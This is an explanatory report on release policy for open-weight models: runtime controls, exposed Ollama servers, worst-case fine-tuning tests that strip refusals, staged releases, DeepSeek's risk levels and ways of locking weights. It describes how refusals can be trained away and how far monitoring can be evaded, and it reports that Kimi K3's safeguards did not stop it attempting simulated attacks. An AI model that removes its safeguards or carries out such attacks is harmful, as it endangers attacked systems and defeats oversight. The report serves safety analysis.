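*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models while they run. Major providers already used the underlying technology for 15 of them commercially. But Ansari concluded that they were reliable only if the company running the model cooperated and its users had no more than moderate skill. Controls that a host runs outside the model have an advantage over safeguards in the weights. They can survive fine-tuning because a user can't retrain a filter that runs on someone else's server.

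Default settings in the software that runs models could affect people who host models themselves. An ordinary installation of Ollama, for example, accepts requests only from the same computer, but its official Docker image, a ready-to-run package often used on servers, accepts them from the network without a password. Online tutorials also routinely tell users to open the ordinary version to the network. In a year of scanning, Xu and colleagues found 152,137 internet addresses with Ollama open to the public. A safe default in one version of a program may therefore do little if other versions lack it and popular guides tell users to change it.

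New defaults also take time to spread. For five security fixes, Xu and colleagues traced the addresses running older versions of Ollama. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% of those addresses had upgraded, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. Some of the machines that disappeared may have upgraded and moved to a new address, which the scan would have missed.

The share of older versions still fell quickly in some cases, because new machines arrived with newer software. After one fix, that share dropped from 61% to 41% in two months. If Ollama added a guard model by default, the guard model would probably reach new installations within months but reach many existing ones only when their owners replaced them.

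### Removal by hosting sites

A hosting site can delete a model or block downloads of it. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive part of the forum 4chan. But 10a Labs' count of uncensored models shows that Hugging Face doesn't remove every model that lacks refusals.

Removing a model from a hosting site mainly affects people who would not look very hard for it, because existing copies stay in circulation. The site also has to find the compressed copies that other accounts have posted. It could do this by comparing weights, since it already holds the files.

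Deleting files has no effect on machines that are already running a model, but cloud companies can shut down a customer's server or cancel the account. In Xu and colleagues' scans, the ten largest cloud and hosting providers accounted for 46.7% of all sightings of exposed Ollama machines, so a few companies could contact the owners of a large share of them. SentinelLABS notes that these controls often don't exist for machines on home networks. It also could not identify the network type of 19% of the machines it found, which makes their owners harder to contact.

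## What does a lab gain by testing altered versions first and releasing in stages?

Until a lab publishes a model's weights, it can change every copy, or postpone or cancel the release. To decide well, it needs to know what others could turn the model into, which ordinary safety tests don't show.

### Testing what a model could become

Labs have often judged the danger of an open-weight release by how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the released version. A determined misuser can train the model to stop refusing or to become better at something dangerous.

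Refusal scores also vary widely between tests. The AI company Thinking Machines published scores for a rival model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the model card for its own model, Inkling, released in July 2026. DeepSeek's model scored 98.6% on the StrongREJECT safety test and 36.0% on FORTRESS, which uses prompts written to get round refusals.

In worst-case testing, the lab takes the part of the misuser before anyone else can:

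1. It decides what kind of misuser to imitate, with what skills and budget.
2. It trains a private copy of the model to comply with harmful requests and to do better in a dangerous field.
3. It measures the copy's abilities and compares them with those of models people can already use, with a fixed limit, or with both.
4. It decides whether to publish the original, and keeps the altered copy private.

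### OpenAI's altered copies of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested altered versions of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. They imitated a misuser who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective internal methods to train one copy for biology and another for cybersecurity. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero, and general ability stayed about the same.

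They compared the biology copy with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
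| Unwritten laboratory know-how | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Lower |
| Long answers about the stages of an attack | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly higher | Lower |

The test with long answers shows why the alteration matters. The version OpenAI meant to release scored about zero because it refused the questions, so testing only that version would have revealed nothing about what the model knew. The altered copy scored above the human experts, who scored about 20%.

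SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered copy did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. The altered copy's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and abandoning promising approaches. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them at least once.

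OpenAI counted these results among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss. They are only an estimate of what a capable misuser could have achieved in August 2025, and that estimate could be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try further pretraining on the hazardous material that OpenAI's data filter had removed. The weights will also remain available while other people's tools improve. For example, better software for running AI agents might make up for the model's poor time management without any change to the model itself.

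A lab can't apply the conclusion to a newer model either. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, affecting every major operating system and browser, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). An open-weight model with comparable skill would need a new test with much harder tasks than the puzzles OpenAI used.

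### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. Thinking Machines tested it and a smaller companion, Inkling-Small, in three ways. Its own staff measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, their ability to apply it, and their responses to harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to draw out their worst-case abilities.

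Thinking Machines' internal results for Inkling were in line with those of other open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful knowledge easier to use, even if the model added no new knowledge.

Inkling's model card says that the company also tested versions with refusals suppressed, but it gives scores only for refusals, not for dangerous knowledge, so readers learn that Inkling passed but not by how much. Wallace and colleagues published scores alongside those of named rivals, so other researchers can dispute OpenAI's judgement and the next lab can compare its own model's scores with theirs.

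### GPT-2 and LLaMA

Testers find only what they think to look for. In a staged release, a lab widens access in steps and uses what it learns at each step to decide on the next.

OpenAI popularised staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it published the weights of four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest.

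| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did or reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Offered the larger versions to partners studying misuse and detection |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on its work with partners and a sample agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model with partners' findings and a detector for its output |

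GPT-2's staged release left an unusual public record of what people learned between stages. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 of the version already public, which suggested that releasing the full model would change little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

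OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but that finding is limited because OpenAI could not see how people used the weights they downloaded at every stage of the release. OpenAI did not fully control the timetable either. In August 2019, two researchers at Brown University published their own replication of the largest version, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Within about a week, someone had posted the files on a public forum for anyone to download.

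Gated access to weights is fragile because each approved person gets a complete copy. If each of 100 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 500 recipients, it would be over 99%. By marking each copy differently, a method researchers have tested for image generators, a lab might be able to identify who leaked a model, but it could not undo the leak.

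There seems to be no public record of Meta learning anything from the approved researchers before the leak. Meta released its next family, Llama 2, that July for almost anyone to download. It included chat versions with refusal training, which the first LLaMA models lacked, but Meta could have added these without a gated stage.

### Hosting a model before publishing it

A lab can avoid the risk of an early leak by hosting the model first, when it can still monitor the model's use and withdraw access. Hosting can also reveal problems too rare for tests to catch. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of producing one. A million conversations on a hosted service would produce about ten, although the lab would still have to notice them.

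Meta offered Muse Spark as a hosted model, and had also released versions 1.1 and 1.2, before it published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Meta gave the open version its extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and says the model met the thresholds in the company's own framework for severe risks. Its announcement doesn't mention any problems found in the hosted service, and Meta promised to publish the full evaluation report later. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the hosted stage improved the open model.

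Thinking Machines has made staged release an explicit policy. It proposes widening access through monitored APIs, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders, choosing at each step "the most open option the evidence supports". On 15 July 2026, the day Inkling came out, the company previewed Inkling-Small but held back its weights until testing was complete, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released the weights 15 days later, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).

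Thinking Machines at first offered its next model, Inkling 2 Small, only through Tinker, its own platform, where customers could also fine-tune it (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 5 November 2026). The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. It had already tested early versions in OpenCode, a coding program, under the name Fledge-Alpha, though the purpose was to see how well they wrote code.

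Hosted fine-tuning gives a lab its best preview of what people will do with the weights, because customers alter the model while the lab can still watch. A week is enough for outside testers to finish a planned set of tests, but it leaves little time for unexpected uses to appear. People determined to misuse the model also have good reason to wait until they can download the weights and work unobserved. A trouble-free hosted stage is therefore better evidence about accidents and casual misuse than about deliberate attacks.

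### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which sets conditions for releasing weights. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but ChinaTechNews reports that it now approves hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so a model that qualifies for the DeepSeek app may not qualify for download.

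DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for the way the model is released reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For downloadable weights, that means testing without the company's server filters. The fullest account of the policy is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), which is in Chinese.

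DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models.

| Level | Ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without server filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
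| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how far the model is from it. For L2 models, the policy prioritises safeguards that still work after release, which favours changes to the weights over server filters. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

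To illustrate how the levels work, suppose DeepSeek could score an invented model, Heron, from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores meaning more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Heron | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 72 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 50 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 66 | L3 |
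| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 38 | L1 |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek classifies each area separately. Heron's skill at manipulation therefore triggers the strictest rule. A rule based on averages would have put Heron at L2, because its average is 55, far below the closed models' 71. DeepSeek could still offer Heron through its app if the model passed the separate assessment for hosted services. To publish the weights, DeepSeek would have to document a safety margin or reduce Heron's skill at manipulation, and also meet the L2 conditions for cyberattacks.

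DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its analysis of safety margins. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams that include safety, legal, product and operations, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports. The committee may invite outside experts but otherwise consists of DeepSeek staff. The policy does require the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether AI companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

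Outsiders will get some evidence from each future model card, which has to name the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. Assessment should also come before release. DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro 0813 in August, but Concordia AI's assessment of the model did not appear until 25 November, too late to affect the release decision.

The tests DeepSeek describes are also less demanding than OpenAI's, because they remove the server filters but leave the model's refusal training intact. Someone who wants to misuse the model can remove the refusals too. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, doing so increased usable dangerous ability more in larger models. DeepSeek would need to test an altered copy to find out what its model can do without refusals.

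### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all compare a new model with models that are already public. The reasoning is that someone who wants to misuse a model gains nothing from a new one if they can already download one that is equally capable. Withholding the new model would then protect nobody and would deprive honest developers, researchers and people defending computer systems of a useful tool.

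Comparing test scores can miss differences that matter to someone who wants to misuse a model. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single processor, while Kimi K2, one of its comparison models, has about a trillion parameters and needs far more equipment. Two models with equal scores may therefore differ greatly in how many people can run them. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use as a possible factor but based their estimate on scores alone. On the other hand, they did not train the rival models for harm, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

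A more serious objection is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts consider anything above 80 unacceptable. If each new release scores 3 points higher than the last, the seventh scores

60 + 7 × 3 = 81.

Each of the seven labs could truthfully say that its model added little. Some might not even detect the increase, since the margins of error in OpenAI's tests were often several points wide. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and recommend that labs also consider absolute risk, the total danger a model poses regardless of what else is available.

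The same effect occurs with Heron under DeepSeek's levels. Suppose DeepSeek holds Heron back, and six months later a rival publishes a model that scores 75 for cyberattacks and 70 for manipulation. Heron is then below the strongest open-weight model in every area, so its level drops to L1 in each, although its weights have not changed. DeepSeek's risk estimates record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could reveal the trend, but the policy calls for a red-line analysis only at L2 and L3.

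Supporters of the marginal approach can reply that a fixed limit achieves little if only one lab observes it. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in four months, holding back delays the danger by four months at most. That delay can still be valuable if software companies use it to fix their products. Thinking Machines similarly argues that a model too risky to publish today may become safer to publish as defences improve. The benefit of waiting depends on whether defenders get access to capable models during the delay and how quickly they act.

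A lab can reasonably estimate what one release would change by comparing its model with public ones. This comparison doesn't show when the general level of risk has become too high, so the lab also needs a limit that stays the same whatever its rivals release. OpenAI's "High" threshold was such a limit, and DeepSeek's red lines are too, though only for models that reach L2.

### How far open models trail closed ones

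The marginal argument is strongest when the public models are nearly as good as the new one. The gap between open and closed models varies by subject. These are the best open-weight and closed-model scores in Thinking Machines' July 2026 comparison of six open-weight models and three closed ones.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 99.2% | 99.9% |
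| Tasks on a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 82.7 | 89.5 |
| Changes to real software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Expert-level questions, without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| Recall of facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 57.0% | 77.3% |

Both kinds of model have improved since then. In a November test of how well models speed up code for graphics processors, the open-weight Kimi K3 solved an average of 55.75 of 69 tasks, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

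In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The delay in a particular field can be much longer than this average.

Cybersecurity may be such a field. The news site Forkast reports preliminary results for Kimi K3, with wide margins of error. K3 completed none of 41 tasks that required running code of the attacker's choice on another system, while the top US models completed 20. In a simulated network without active defenders, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the US models reached step 28.5. The older open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

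If these results hold up, the marginal argument would support publishing another model as good at maths as the best closed ones, but not one that matched them at hacking. The second model would give everyone an ability previously available only through hosted services, where a lab can monitor users and close accounts. The gap also gives defenders time to prepare, because they know what the next open-weight models will probably be able to do.

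### Publishing only part of a model

Some proposals would let people run a model on their own machines while the lab keeps control of an essential part. None is yet practical for large models in general use.

With a split model, the lab publishes most of the layers and runs the rest on its own server. The model uses every layer to generate a token, so the user's machine has to contact the lab for each token. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, network delays add 50 seconds to a 1,000-token reply. The model can't run offline, and the lab receives information about the user's text, so two of the main reasons for choosing open weights no longer apply. If the missing part is small, someone may be able to train a replacement for it.

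A hardware lock uses encrypted weights that only an approved processor can decrypt, inside a protected area that its owner can't read. Some data-centre processors have such areas, but most home computers have nothing suitable for a large model. The protection also has to withstand owners who can take the machine apart, and security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas this way. One successful extraction would be enough for someone to put an unlocked copy online.

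Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, can in principle protect the weights even while the model runs. But it makes the calculation at least thousands of times slower, which rules it out for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The model's answers are also encrypted, so the lab would have to decrypt each one or hand over the key.

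Leaving a dangerous subject out of the published copy avoids these problems, because the user's copy contains nothing to unlock. GRAM, which puts sensitive subjects in removable modules, could make this possible, but Anthropic describes it as early research that nobody has tested at the scale of the strongest models or in a production training process. The tests so far measured how well the models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. Like data filtering, GRAM may fail to separate out dangerous abilities that are closely tied to general knowledge.
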